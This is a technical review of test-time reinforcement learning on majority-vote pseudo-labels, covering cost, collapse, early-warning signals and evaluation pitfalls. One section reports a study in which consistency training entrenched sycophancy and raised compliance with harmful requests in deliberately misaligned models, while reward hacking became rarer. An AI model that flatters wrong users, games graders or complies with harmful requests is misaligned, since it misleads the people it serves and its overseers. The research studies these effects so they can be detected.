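With a majority vote, training on one question and resetting has even less to offer, because the vote already provides the answer. Training on single problems has worked well where something outside the model checks the attempts. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems and, when stuck on a problem, trains further on variations of it. A proof checker verifies which attempts succeed. *Agentic-TTT* also argues that a system serving mixed requests should choose for each request whether to adapt, use the frozen model, or reuse an existing adaptation.

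Some methods fall between keeping every update and resetting the weights after every batch. A program can restore the original weights after a fixed number of questions, or whenever accuracy on a small labelled check set falls. It can also penalise movement away from the original weights. Corrales and Ríos Insua treat the original training as a prior, a starting belief about the weights that new data can shift only gradually. Their approach is related to elastic weight consolidation, which most strongly resists changes to the weights that mattered most in the original training.

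### Delay and cost per question

TTRL generates 64 solutions per question on each pass. It makes 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over AMC and 80 over AIME 2024, for totals of 640, 1,920 and 5,120 solutions per question. A single-pass stream with the same settings would generate only 64, so the published gains on AIME come from 80 times as much sampling per question.

Gkountouras and colleagues measured GPU-hours on AMC that work out to about 5.9 GPU-minutes per question for TTRL and 52 GPU-seconds for CANON. If one question arrived every minute, TTRL would need about six GPUs to keep up, and CANON one. Small batches use GPUs less efficiently, so a real stream would probably take more GPU time per question. CANON uses less compute because it samples only once, which also makes it easier to run on a stream in batches.

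*SelectTTRL* (2026) points out that TTRL uses about the same computation on every question, even those that contribute little to training. This is harder to fix in a stream. With the whole set, a program can sample a few solutions for every question and use the remaining computation on the questions where those solutions disagree. In a stream, it has to decide how much computation to use on each question without knowing whether a more useful one will follow.

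The user waits for all the solutions and the training if the model updates before answering, but only for the answer if it updates afterward, since the training can then run in the background. In a batch of five, the first person to ask also waits for the other four to ask.

### Which protocol suits which use

Transductive adaptation suits a fixed collection with no urgent deadline, such as a backlog of several thousand questions that an organisation wants answered by the end of the week. The program can make several passes over the questions and check the mix of answers before delivering them all. For a one-off collection, it may not matter whether the adapted model does well on other questions.

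Answering before updating suits a continuing service, such as a tutoring system whose questions are similar from week to week. Early answers get no benefit, so the stream has to be long enough for later gains to make up for them, and the operator needs a labelled check set to catch drift and forgetting. Updating before answering makes sense when the input is unusual, as with noisy audio, and people can tolerate a short wait. Adapting to one question and then resetting the model suits a single hard problem with a checker, or unrelated requests. It also prevents one user's questions from influencing another user's answers.

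Many services could avoid the choice by storing the day's questions and training on them overnight. Niu and colleagues don't count this as test-time learning if the improvement arrives only through a separate training pipeline. The training doesn't change replies already sent, and the adapted model answers the next day's questions, which it has never seen. Such a system therefore needs an inductive evaluation, and the large transductive gains on AIME and AMC are weak evidence of how well it would do.

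## How wrong majorities grow, and when to stop training

When a model trains on its majority answers, a wrong answer that wins the vote on a question becomes more probable and gets a larger share of the next vote. Agreement rises whether the model is settling on a wrong answer or the correct one, so a run that is going wrong can appear to be improving for a while.

### One question over several rounds

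He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how much a single vote can change a question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) Their training objective rewards the majority answer and penalises the model for moving away from its current probabilities, and a constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the majority answer has share $p$, and training on that one vote ran until it stopped improving the objective, the new share would be

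$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update takes one step in that direction, so it multiplies the odds by a smaller factor.

Suppose, in an invented example, that 55% of a model's solutions to a question initially give the same wrong answer and the other 45% give the correct one. Each training round takes a vote among 15 solutions and multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5. The table shows what happens if the wrong answer keeps winning.

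| Votes the wrong answer has won | Share of the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer | Chance that the correct answer wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 0.04% |

The first vote matters most. If the correct answer wins it, the two shares almost exactly swap, and later rounds favour the correct answer. Over all possible sequences of votes, the correct answer ends up dominant about 27% of the time, well below its starting share of 45%. Voting over more samples would lower that figure, because it picks the leading answer more reliably.

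The example ignores training on other questions, which changes the same weights and can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. He et al. tested both cases with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a reward for confident solutions in place of the vote. When they trained on 25 MATH-500 questions one at a time, the greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only 3. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its first answer. They also trained separately on six questions where the most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong, and the model's answers to two questions outside those six changed from wrong to right.

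### What happened to individual questions

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each question through TTRL training. They used three models on four benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500), with 64 solutions per vote. For each question, they compared the share of correct solutions at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five. The main categories are:

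- always right: at least 70% correct at the start and at least 60% at the end
- degraded: at least 50% correct at the start and more than 20 points lower at the end
- learned: under 15% correct at the start and at least 50% at the end

Pooling the three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, Lin and colleagues found that 44.5% of questions were always right, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% learned. Degraded questions therefore outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1. The models differed enormously, as their results on MATH-500 show:

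| Model | Always right | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The pooled figure mostly reflects one run. MATH-500 supplies 500 of every 530 questions, and Llama's 269 degraded questions there make up nearly four fifths of the degraded questions in the pool. The ratio also depends on a narrow definition of learning. Lin and colleagues don't count a question that goes from 20% correct to 90% as learned, because it started above 15%. They classify it as "marginal stable". Many of the largest gains in the CANON experiments came from such questions.

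Self-training did damage Llama, but this may be partly because the training went on too long. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes over MATH-500, whereas Zuo and colleagues made 10. With 10 passes, the same model reached 61.6% in the TTRL baseline of *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared with 52.1% in Lin and colleagues' run. The 52.1% probably comes from an earlier checkpoint, since the question categories imply a final accuracy of at most about 44%. If so, the model had passed its peak before training ended.

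Fewer questions degraded where the model had few correct answers to begin with. On AIME 2024, 76.7% of questions were always wrong for Llama, and only 3.3% degraded.

### The flip rate as an early warning

On the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues use the term "correct-answer extinction window" for the period in which the correct answer can still win. They track this window with the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. For a single question, the flip rate is the share of the last five steps in which the majority answer changed.

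Measuring the flip rate requires no labels. It rose while the model's solutions to a question were still split between answers and fell as they converged on one. Single-sample accuracy visibly dropped only after that. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of solutions while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it fell.

The flip rate is how often a question's majority answer changes between votes. When it falls, pseudo-labels need checking soon, while the correct answer still appears among the samples. A falling rate doesn't show whether the majority answers are correct, because flips stop when a question settles on either a right or a wrong answer. A single-pass stream has no flip rate, because each question is voted on only once.

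Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes in three ways:

1. It gives less weight to questions whose majority answer keeps changing. A question that flipped in 2 of the last 5 steps gets a weight of 0.8. If its agreement is also above 0.6, that falls to 0.56. A question that has never had a contested vote but has high agreement gets 0.85, in case the model is consistently wrong.
2. While the flip rate is above 0.3, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least 8 votes, so that a correct minority doesn't vanish.
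3. It skips 70% of the updates on questions that once had competing answers and now have average agreement above 0.5, up to a quarter of the questions per step.

In the first intervention, the weight has to multiply the question's loss, not its rewards. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel the weight.

The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks, in percent.

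| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Best single intervention | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

About two thirds of TTRL-Guard's gain over TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a difference of about two and a half questions. The evidence on individual questions is stronger. For Llama on MATH-500, the share of questions that lost accuracy (including smaller declines) fell from 60.2% with TTRL to 28.0% with TTRL-Guard, and the share that were always right rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. The share that were always wrong barely changed, from 36.4% to 35.2%, so TTRL-Guard mainly preserves what the model can already do.

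Lin and colleagues say the method works best when the model starts at roughly 30% to 70% accuracy, and that its settings may need retuning for each dataset, which is difficult without labels. The method barely beat TTRL in Gkountouras and colleagues' comparison on AMC, probably because most of the questions there were already unanimous and few were at risk.

### One answer for every question

In the runs above, the model settles on a separate answer for each question. Longer training on many questions can end with the model giving the same answer to all of them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on majority votes. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and another asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct answers, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but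 gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the solutions agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes of 32 solutions and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training data. They used three training sets: 919 old AIME problems, 12,000 problems from MATH, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398. At its best, the model reached roughly double its starting accuracy whichever set it trained on, and with the AIME and MATH sets it did as well as a model trained on the true answers.

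On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, about halfway through the first pass, and then collapsed. The model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. At the same time, the reward jumped, as did the KL divergence from the original model (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse. The training objective allows this because giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward. Once all solutions agree, the update is zero, so further training doesn't undo the collapse.

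Training on AIME 2024's 30 questions didn't collapse this way. The model settled on one answer per question, the updates faded and accuracy held. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small set runs out of disagreement before the model finds the shortcut, while a large one keeps supplying new questions that reward it. They tested three remedies on DAPO:

- Stopping early, using labels for 1% of the questions (about 174). Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small check set located the peak well.
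- Taking one vote with the original model and training on those fixed labels. This was much more stable and did about as well as updating the votes. A universal answer like 0 can't earn rewards if the stored label is something else, but a wrong stored label never gets corrected.
- Training only on the third of the questions with the highest agreement. The model kept improving for three passes and came close to the results of training on true answers for all of DAPO.

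The third result adds to the case for starting with easy questions, at least when the model is scored on other questions.

### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

Peize Ding (2026), not the Ding of the tail-narrowing study, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. The paper reports that He and colleagues found training stable on up to 128 questions, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to high rewards for wrong answers. MATH-500 has 500 questions, just below the larger size.

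The model has $N$ questions with two possible answers, "+" and "−". Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the language model answers "+" to question $i$, and $p_i$ the matching probability. For votes of three solutions, the average push from training is

$$F(z_i)=p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i-1),$$

which is positive when "+" leads and negative when "−" leads. Because the questions share weights, each also feels the push on the others:

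$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\overline F$ is the average push over all questions, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared weights move every answer in the same direction. Those weights might control the answer format or a number the model tends to give.

If half the questions lean each way, the pushes cancel and $\overline F$ is zero. Suppose random sampling then tips every question slightly towards "+". The pushes no longer cancel, and the shift grows for as long as the questions are undecided, with $p_i$ between about 0.21 and 0.79. It shrinks once they are decided. A question gets only $1/N$ of the training, so with more questions each takes longer to decide, and the shared shift has more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in at roughly

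$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where $F_0$ is the size of the push on each question at the start and $F^*=0.096$ is the largest value it can take.

With $\lambda=0.1$ and a model that gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, $F_0$ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 500 questions (the simulations gave 536). At 73%, the formula gives about 4,500, and above 79% the simulated model never collapses. In collapsing runs, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

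Ding tested the idea on a small neural network that judges whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version of the network built without any shared direction never collapsed. Adding a shared direction back caused collapse, and the ordinary network collapsed more often with more questions or a less confident starting model. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula can't be relied on as a safety limit. One network that the theory rated as stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, and predictions from the starting network were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

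A bonus for keeping "+" and "−" balanced across questions stopped the network from giving every question the same answer. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the task. A normal mix of answers is therefore only weak evidence that the network is still accurate.

### Rewarding rare answers

Another way to counter collapse is to give the model a bonus for unusual answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large the bonus has to be for a single question. An answer that appears $n$ times in a group of $G$ solutions gets an extra reward of $c\log(G/n)$.

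If seven solutions in a group of 8 give the majority answer and one gives another, each of the seven receives a reward of $1+0.13c$ and the other receives $2.08c$. The lone solution receives the larger reward if $c$ exceeds $1/\log 7$, or 0.51. For a group of $G$ solutions with one different answer, the threshold is $1/\log(G-1)$, which falls to 0.24 for 64 solutions.

This assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus added afterwards must offset GRPO's heavy penalty on a lone dissenter, whose advantage is −2.65, compared with +0.38 for each majority answer. Undoing a near-collapse then takes a $c$ of about 1.55, and preventing one when the answers start out varied takes about 1.4.

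Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 questions, half of which they chose because the model's most common answer was wrong. They counted an unsettled question as collapsed once one answer had at least 95% of the usable solutions. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the unsettled questions had collapsed. With a bonus of $c=0.6$ added before the division, at most 2% had collapsed. Adding the same bonus after the division had almost no effect, and 62% to 77% collapsed.

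With the bonus, more questions had a correct answer among the model's samples, but each sample was less likely to be correct. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 solutions was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it, while single-sample accuracy was 36.5% with it and 48.1% without. When a separately trained scoring model picked the best of 32 solutions, the untrained model did best on these deliberately difficult questions, with 60.3% accuracy compared with 56.9% after training with the bonus and 52.6% after training without it.

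Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes which one is most probable. Correcting a wrong majority requires information about which answer is right.

### Checking answers outside the model

*TRUER* (2026) reports that after ordinary TTRL, a correct answer is often still among 32 solutions when the vote picks a wrong one, and that most of the remaining reward errors are rewards for wrong solutions. An outside check could fix some of these errors.

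*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tests a method called T³RL. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and a code interpreter runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as several votes instead of one (five in the main experiments). Suppose a wrong answer has 8 votes and the correct one has 4. If two correct solutions pass the check and no wrong one does, the correct answer wins by 12 to 8. If one wrong solution also passes by mistake, the vote is tied at 12 to 12.

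T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, and this consistency across models is more persuasive than any single gain. The average gain per model was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest single gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% with T³RL and 15.8% with TTRL, a difference of one and a half questions.

The checker was poor. It judged about 73% to 75% of solutions correctly, and fewer than 40% of the solutions it passed were right. A pass still raised the odds that a solution was correct, which explains why extra votes helped while throwing out every solution that failed was less reliable. Other ablations on AIME 2024 with the same 1.5B model showed that:

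- Running the code added 2.5 points to having the second model judge the solutions by reading them (20.8% against 18.3%).
- Letting the trained model check its own solutions gave 16.7%, only slightly above TTRL.
- With checks, 16 solutions per question reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64.

A more reliable check has a much larger effect. On logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 52.1% before training. Training with TTRL lowered that to 48.6%, while training with T³RL raised it to 78.5%. T³RL's checker translated the solution into logical constraints for Z3, a program that tests whether they can all be true at once. Z3 can solve these puzzles on its own once they are translated correctly, so the labels came close to true answers.

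### Making bad habits consistent

Training a model to agree with itself may also strengthen behaviour unrelated to accuracy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. They applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and measured the misbehaviour before and after.

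Five of the methods fine-tune the model on labels it generates itself, for example by keeping the most probable of three answers. The other two, BCT and ACT, train the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it does without the cue, with BCT matching the text of the response and ACT matching the model's internal activity. None of the seven methods uses reinforcement learning on majority votes, so the results apply to TTRL only by analogy.

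| Behaviour | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Average change with ACT (points) | Average change with BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after narrow training) | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations (relying on irrelevant cues) | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
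| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

In the sycophancy test, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, and ask if that is right. The sycophantic models confirmed such answers in much the same words each time, while reward hacking took many forms. Africa and Mani think this is why consistency training strengthened sycophancy and weakened reward hacking. That matches the voting loop, where a mistake survives if the model makes it the same way every time.

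In a control experiment, fine-tuning on a single greedy answer per prompt, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Choosing the most probable answer raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8. Ordinary instruction tuning gave some protection. In Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models but lowered it by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones.

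Africa and Mani also found that the average score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Their models had artificial faults, and language models judged many of the results, so the size of these effects in ordinary models is uncertain. Running the same safety tests before and after self-training takes little compute compared with the training itself.

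### What to log and when to stop

All but the last of these measurements work without labels.

| Log on every pass | Normal | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer to each question, and the flip rate | Flips rise early, then fade | A question with strong agreement switches to a different answer |
| Average agreement | Rises gradually | Jumps within a few steps |
| The most common pseudo-label across questions | A few coincidences | Unrelated questions share an answer |
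| KL divergence from the original model | Grows slowly | Jumps together with agreement |
| Solution length and share of usable answers | Steady after early changes | Very short, repetitive or garbled solutions |
| Accuracy on labelled questions outside the test set | Rises, then levels off | Falls on two checks in a row |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If correct answers are spread evenly over that range, the chance that three or more of 30 questions share an answer is only about 0.4%, so the same pseudo-label on three questions is suspicious. For multiple-choice questions, the check is to compare how often each letter appears with its expected share.

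1. Save the original model and a checkpoint after each pass, and set a maximum number of passes in advance. TTRL's 10 passes over MATH-500 are a better starting point than 30.
2. Run any outside checks early, on the questions whose majority answers are still changing.
3. With a few hundred questions or more, keep a labelled check set. With 174 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is about 4 points, so sample several solutions per question before acting on a small drop.
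4. Stop when most questions are unanimous, because further updates mainly put the remaining questions at risk.
5. Stop immediately if agreement and KL divergence jump together, or if one answer starts to spread. Go back to the checkpoint with the best labelled accuracy, or to the last one before the jump if there are no labels. Training further from a collapsed model won't repair it.
6. Change something before resuming. The options with the best evidence are fixed labels from the original model and training on the questions with the highest agreement. The second suits models that will answer other questions, since it gives up on the hardest part of a test set.
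7. Repeat the safety tests on the checkpoint chosen for use, including one for agreement with users who are wrong.

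## Checking whether the model improved

A run with none of these warning signs can still leave the user worse off than voting with the original model. Papers on self-training usually report how much single-sample accuracy rose on the questions the model trained on. This rise is weak evidence of improvement until someone has compared the trained model's accuracy with that of the original model's vote, tested the trained model on new questions, repeated the training with meaningless rewards, and allowed for the noise of small tests.

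### The original model's vote

Anyone who samples solutions for training can answer each question by taking a vote among the samples, without training the model. The trained model therefore has to beat the original model's vote accuracy, not just its single-sample accuracy.

On AMC, one greedy answer from the CANON-trained model is correct 76.7% of the time, up from 67.1% before training. A vote over 32 solutions from the original model reaches 83.1%. On all five benchmarks that Gkountouras and colleagues used, single samples from the trained model scored 4 to 12 points below the original model's vote. CANON trains on the same 32 solutions that the vote needs, so a user who wants one answer to each of the 83 questions is better off voting with the original model and skipping the training. Voting with the trained model reached 85.5%, two more questions right than the original model's vote.

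TTRL's results look much better on this test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, Zuo and colleagues found that single-sample accuracy after training was over 20 points above the original model's 16-sample vote. With the 7B version and 64 samples, it beat the original vote on every benchmark they tried. But the small model scored only 48.9% after training. If both figures come from the same evaluation, its original vote scored about 29% or lower, so voting added almost nothing to its original single-sample accuracy of 28.6%. In the CANON experiments, voting added 17 points. Unfinished solutions are a likely cause of the difference, since a vote can't recover an answer that hardly any solution reached.

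On programming problems, voting also did better than training. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, ran 64 programs per problem on shared test inputs and chose the one whose outputs most often matched the others'. They then used the agreed outputs as pseudo-labels for TTRL. On LiveCodeBench, the original model solved 30.8% of problems with one sample and 41.2% by vote. Training raised the single-sample score to 36.9% at best, and voting with that trained model gave 40.5%.

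Training reduces total sampling if the model later answers many more questions with one sample each. With its published settings, TTRL samples 159,360 solutions to train on AMC. A vote over 32 samples uses 31 more than a single answer, so training saves sampling only after about 5,100 further questions, even ignoring the compute for weight updates. This also assumes that the trained model's single answers to new questions are as good as the original model's votes. But after training on AMC, CANON's single samples scored 39.5% on AIME 2024, where the original model's vote scored 56.7%.

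### Measuring the original model fairly

A gain also looks larger if the original model's measured score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning with official or standardised ones. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below these, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the original model does when tested properly. Better prompts, answer extraction, temperatures and token limits would have produced the same improvement without training.

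The token limit can affect scores almost as much as the training does. When Gkountouras and colleagues cut the limit from 4,608 tokens to 3,072, the original model's AMC score fell from 66.0% to 57.3%, and the CANON-trained model's fell from 76.5% to 69.2%. The gain from training was similar at both limits, 10.5 points at the higher and 11.9 at the lower. But testing the original model at the lower limit and the trained one at the higher limit would show a gain of 19 points.

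Prompt format is another source of error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with and without its official chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message starts and ends. The template sharply lowered the base model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning then raised it to roughly what the base model scored with greedy decoding and no template. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the model adapting to the format.

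### Sharpening or learning

A simple form of sharpening raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results, much as a lower temperature does. The table shows the effect of cubing the probabilities for two invented questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, before → after | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.0005 |
| Leading wrong answer | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.72 |
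| Other wrong answer | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.40 → 0.28 |
| Correct at least once in 32 samples | 100% → 100% | 81% → 2% |

Average single-sample accuracy rises from 22.5% to 26.1%, although the model has learned nothing and now almost never answers the second question correctly. Sharpening can't change which answer is most probable, so it can't fix a question whose most probable answer is wrong. It also can't produce correct answers to a question the model had no chance of answering correctly.

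Neither limit is exact in real measurements. A vote over 32 samples will sometimes miss a correct answer that leads by 0.40 to 0.35. Sharpening makes such misses rarer, so vote accuracy can rise a little even if the model has learned nothing. A correct answer with a probability of 3% can be the most likely one if the wrong answers are scattered. It fails to appear in 32 samples 38% of the time, and sharpening can make it appear.

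Gkountouras and colleagues offer the best evidence that self-training does more than sharpen the model's output distribution. Pass@32 is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 32 samples.

| Benchmark | Pass@32, before → after | Vote, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 85.5 → 90.4 | 83.1 → 85.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 → 66.7 | 56.7 → 60.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7 → 63.3 | 43.3 → 46.7 |
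| GPQA | 74.2 → 73.7 | 62.1 → 64.7 |
| MATH500 | 97.2 → 96.8 | 95.4 → 95.2 |

The majority vote gained 2.4 to 3.3 points on the four harder benchmarks, or two, one, one and five questions. On AMC, AIME 2024 and GPQA together, 19 majority answers went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. If training had no effect on the vote, a split at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training improved the vote.

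The pass@32 evidence is stronger, at least in maths. On AMC and AIME 2024, eight questions went from never solved to solved at least once, and one went the other way. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time. On AIME 2025, the number of questions solved at least once rose from 14 to 19. On ten AMC questions, the original model had no correct solution in two separate sets of 32 samples per question, 640 attempts in all. The trained model had 8 correct solutions in 320 attempts. That is a real improvement, but one success in 40 attempts isn't much use to someone who wants an answer.

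Lin and colleagues' per-question tracking seems to contradict this. They found that TTRL taught the models to answer almost no new questions, and they conclude that its main effect is sharpening. Three differences explain at least part of the disagreement.

Lin and colleagues' narrow definition of learning requires a final accuracy of at least 50%. The ten AMC questions above average 2.5% after CANON training, so none of them can have met this threshold. Some of the 11 questions that CANON raised from an average of 11% to 51% may have met it.

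Qwen3-4B scored 52.9% on MATH-500 before TTRL and 89.1% after it, yet Lin and colleagues class 74.4% of the questions as right from the start and only 0.4% as learned. They count a question as right from the start if the model's accuracy on it is at least 70% early in training, so those questions alone contribute at least 52 points. That fits a starting score of 52.9% only if accuracy was close to 70% on nearly all of them and the model failed nearly every other question. More likely, the largest gains came before the first checkpoints they used, or the 52.9% came from a less favourable test. Either way, their counts leave most of the 36-point gain unexplained.

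**Method.** CANON makes a single pass over the questions. TTRL makes many, and it does seem to narrow what the model can do. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Qwen2.5-3B trained with TTRL on AIME 2025 and then took other tests:

| Test | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after | Pass@16, before | Pass@16, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 23.2 | 27.3 | 67.5 | 54.2 |
| MATH-500 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 86.4 | 84.8 |
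| Minerva | 21.4 | 23.4 | 50.0 | 48.9 |

Single-sample accuracy improved on all three benchmarks, but on AMC the model could no longer solve 11 of the 56 questions it used to solve in 16 attempts. With SCRL in place of TTRL, the share of AMC questions solved in 16 attempts fell only to 60.2%. In the programming experiments, the share of problems with a correct program among 64 samples fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, and it fell in all four versions of the training that Launer and colleagues tried. They think the model's samples often agreed on wrong programs, so wrong solutions earned rewards.

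A model can also lead at one sample and fall behind at many, so Gkountouras and colleagues drew 64 fresh samples per AMC question.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 82.3 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| After one round of CANON | 77.1 | 87.9 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| After two rounds | 75.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.4 |

One round of self-training improved the results in every column, but a second lost some of the gain in each. The tests stopped at 64 samples, and in earlier studies of reinforcement learning, the trained model typically fell behind beyond that number.

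### Questions the model did not train on

Transductive scores can't show whether a model got better at solving problems or adjusted to the particular questions it trained on. Gkountouras and colleagues trained on the 83 AMC questions and then tested the resulting weights on three other benchmarks.

| Training on AMC | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 32.5 | 30.1 | 43.9 |
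| TTRL | 70.3 | 36.7 | 31.3 | 45.0 |
| CANON | 76.5 | 39.5 | 32.6 | 48.9 |
| GRPO with true answers, 180 steps | 79.6 | 39.7 | 30.4 | 47.6 |

GRPO with true answers did best on the 83 questions it trained on, but its 3-point lead over CANON disappeared on other tests, so that lead was probably specific to those questions. CANON kept about two thirds of its gain on AIME 2024 and about half on GPQA, which isn't a maths test. Its gain on AIME 2025 was 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +6.8.

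Training on a larger set of 339 unlabelled maths questions gave similar results. On AIME 2024, CANON scored 41.7%, TTRL 39.4% and GRPO with true answers 39.0%. The interval for CANON's lead over TTRL runs from −2.4 to +9.2, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three beat the original model's 32.5%. However, CANON's vote accuracy ended below the original model's.

Gains shrink as the new questions get less similar to the training questions. Training Qwen3.5-4B with CANON on 128 problems from OmniMath, a collection of olympiad problems, raised its single-sample accuracy by 9.2 points on those problems, 4.9 on harder ones from the same collection, 0.6 on AMC and 3.9 on GPQA. Despite the small gain on AMC, vote accuracy there fell from 86.8% to 79.5%, a loss of six questions. The effect was smaller in programming. When Launer and colleagues trained on half of the problems, single-sample accuracy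 on the other half rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure.

### Training with meaningless rewards

Transfer doesn't prove that the votes did the teaching. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with GRPO on a large set of maths questions and replaced the usual reward with worse and worse ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by:

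| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matches a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 for half of the solutions | 21.4 |
| Contains a boxed answer, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced about four fifths of the gain that majority-vote rewards did. If the experiment had tested only majority votes, the whole 27-point gain would have seemed to come from voting.

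Spurious rewards helped mostly Qwen models and nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. When Shao and colleagues reran TTRL on ten models, it also worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others. Zuo and colleagues got better results with TTRL on non-Qwen models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 11.9 points on AMC and 17.7 on MATH-500, and Mistral-Nemo gained 9.4 and 10.2, although it fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME 2024. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict. Since random rewards rarely help Llama, the Llama gains are better evidence that voting helps than the much larger Qwen gains.

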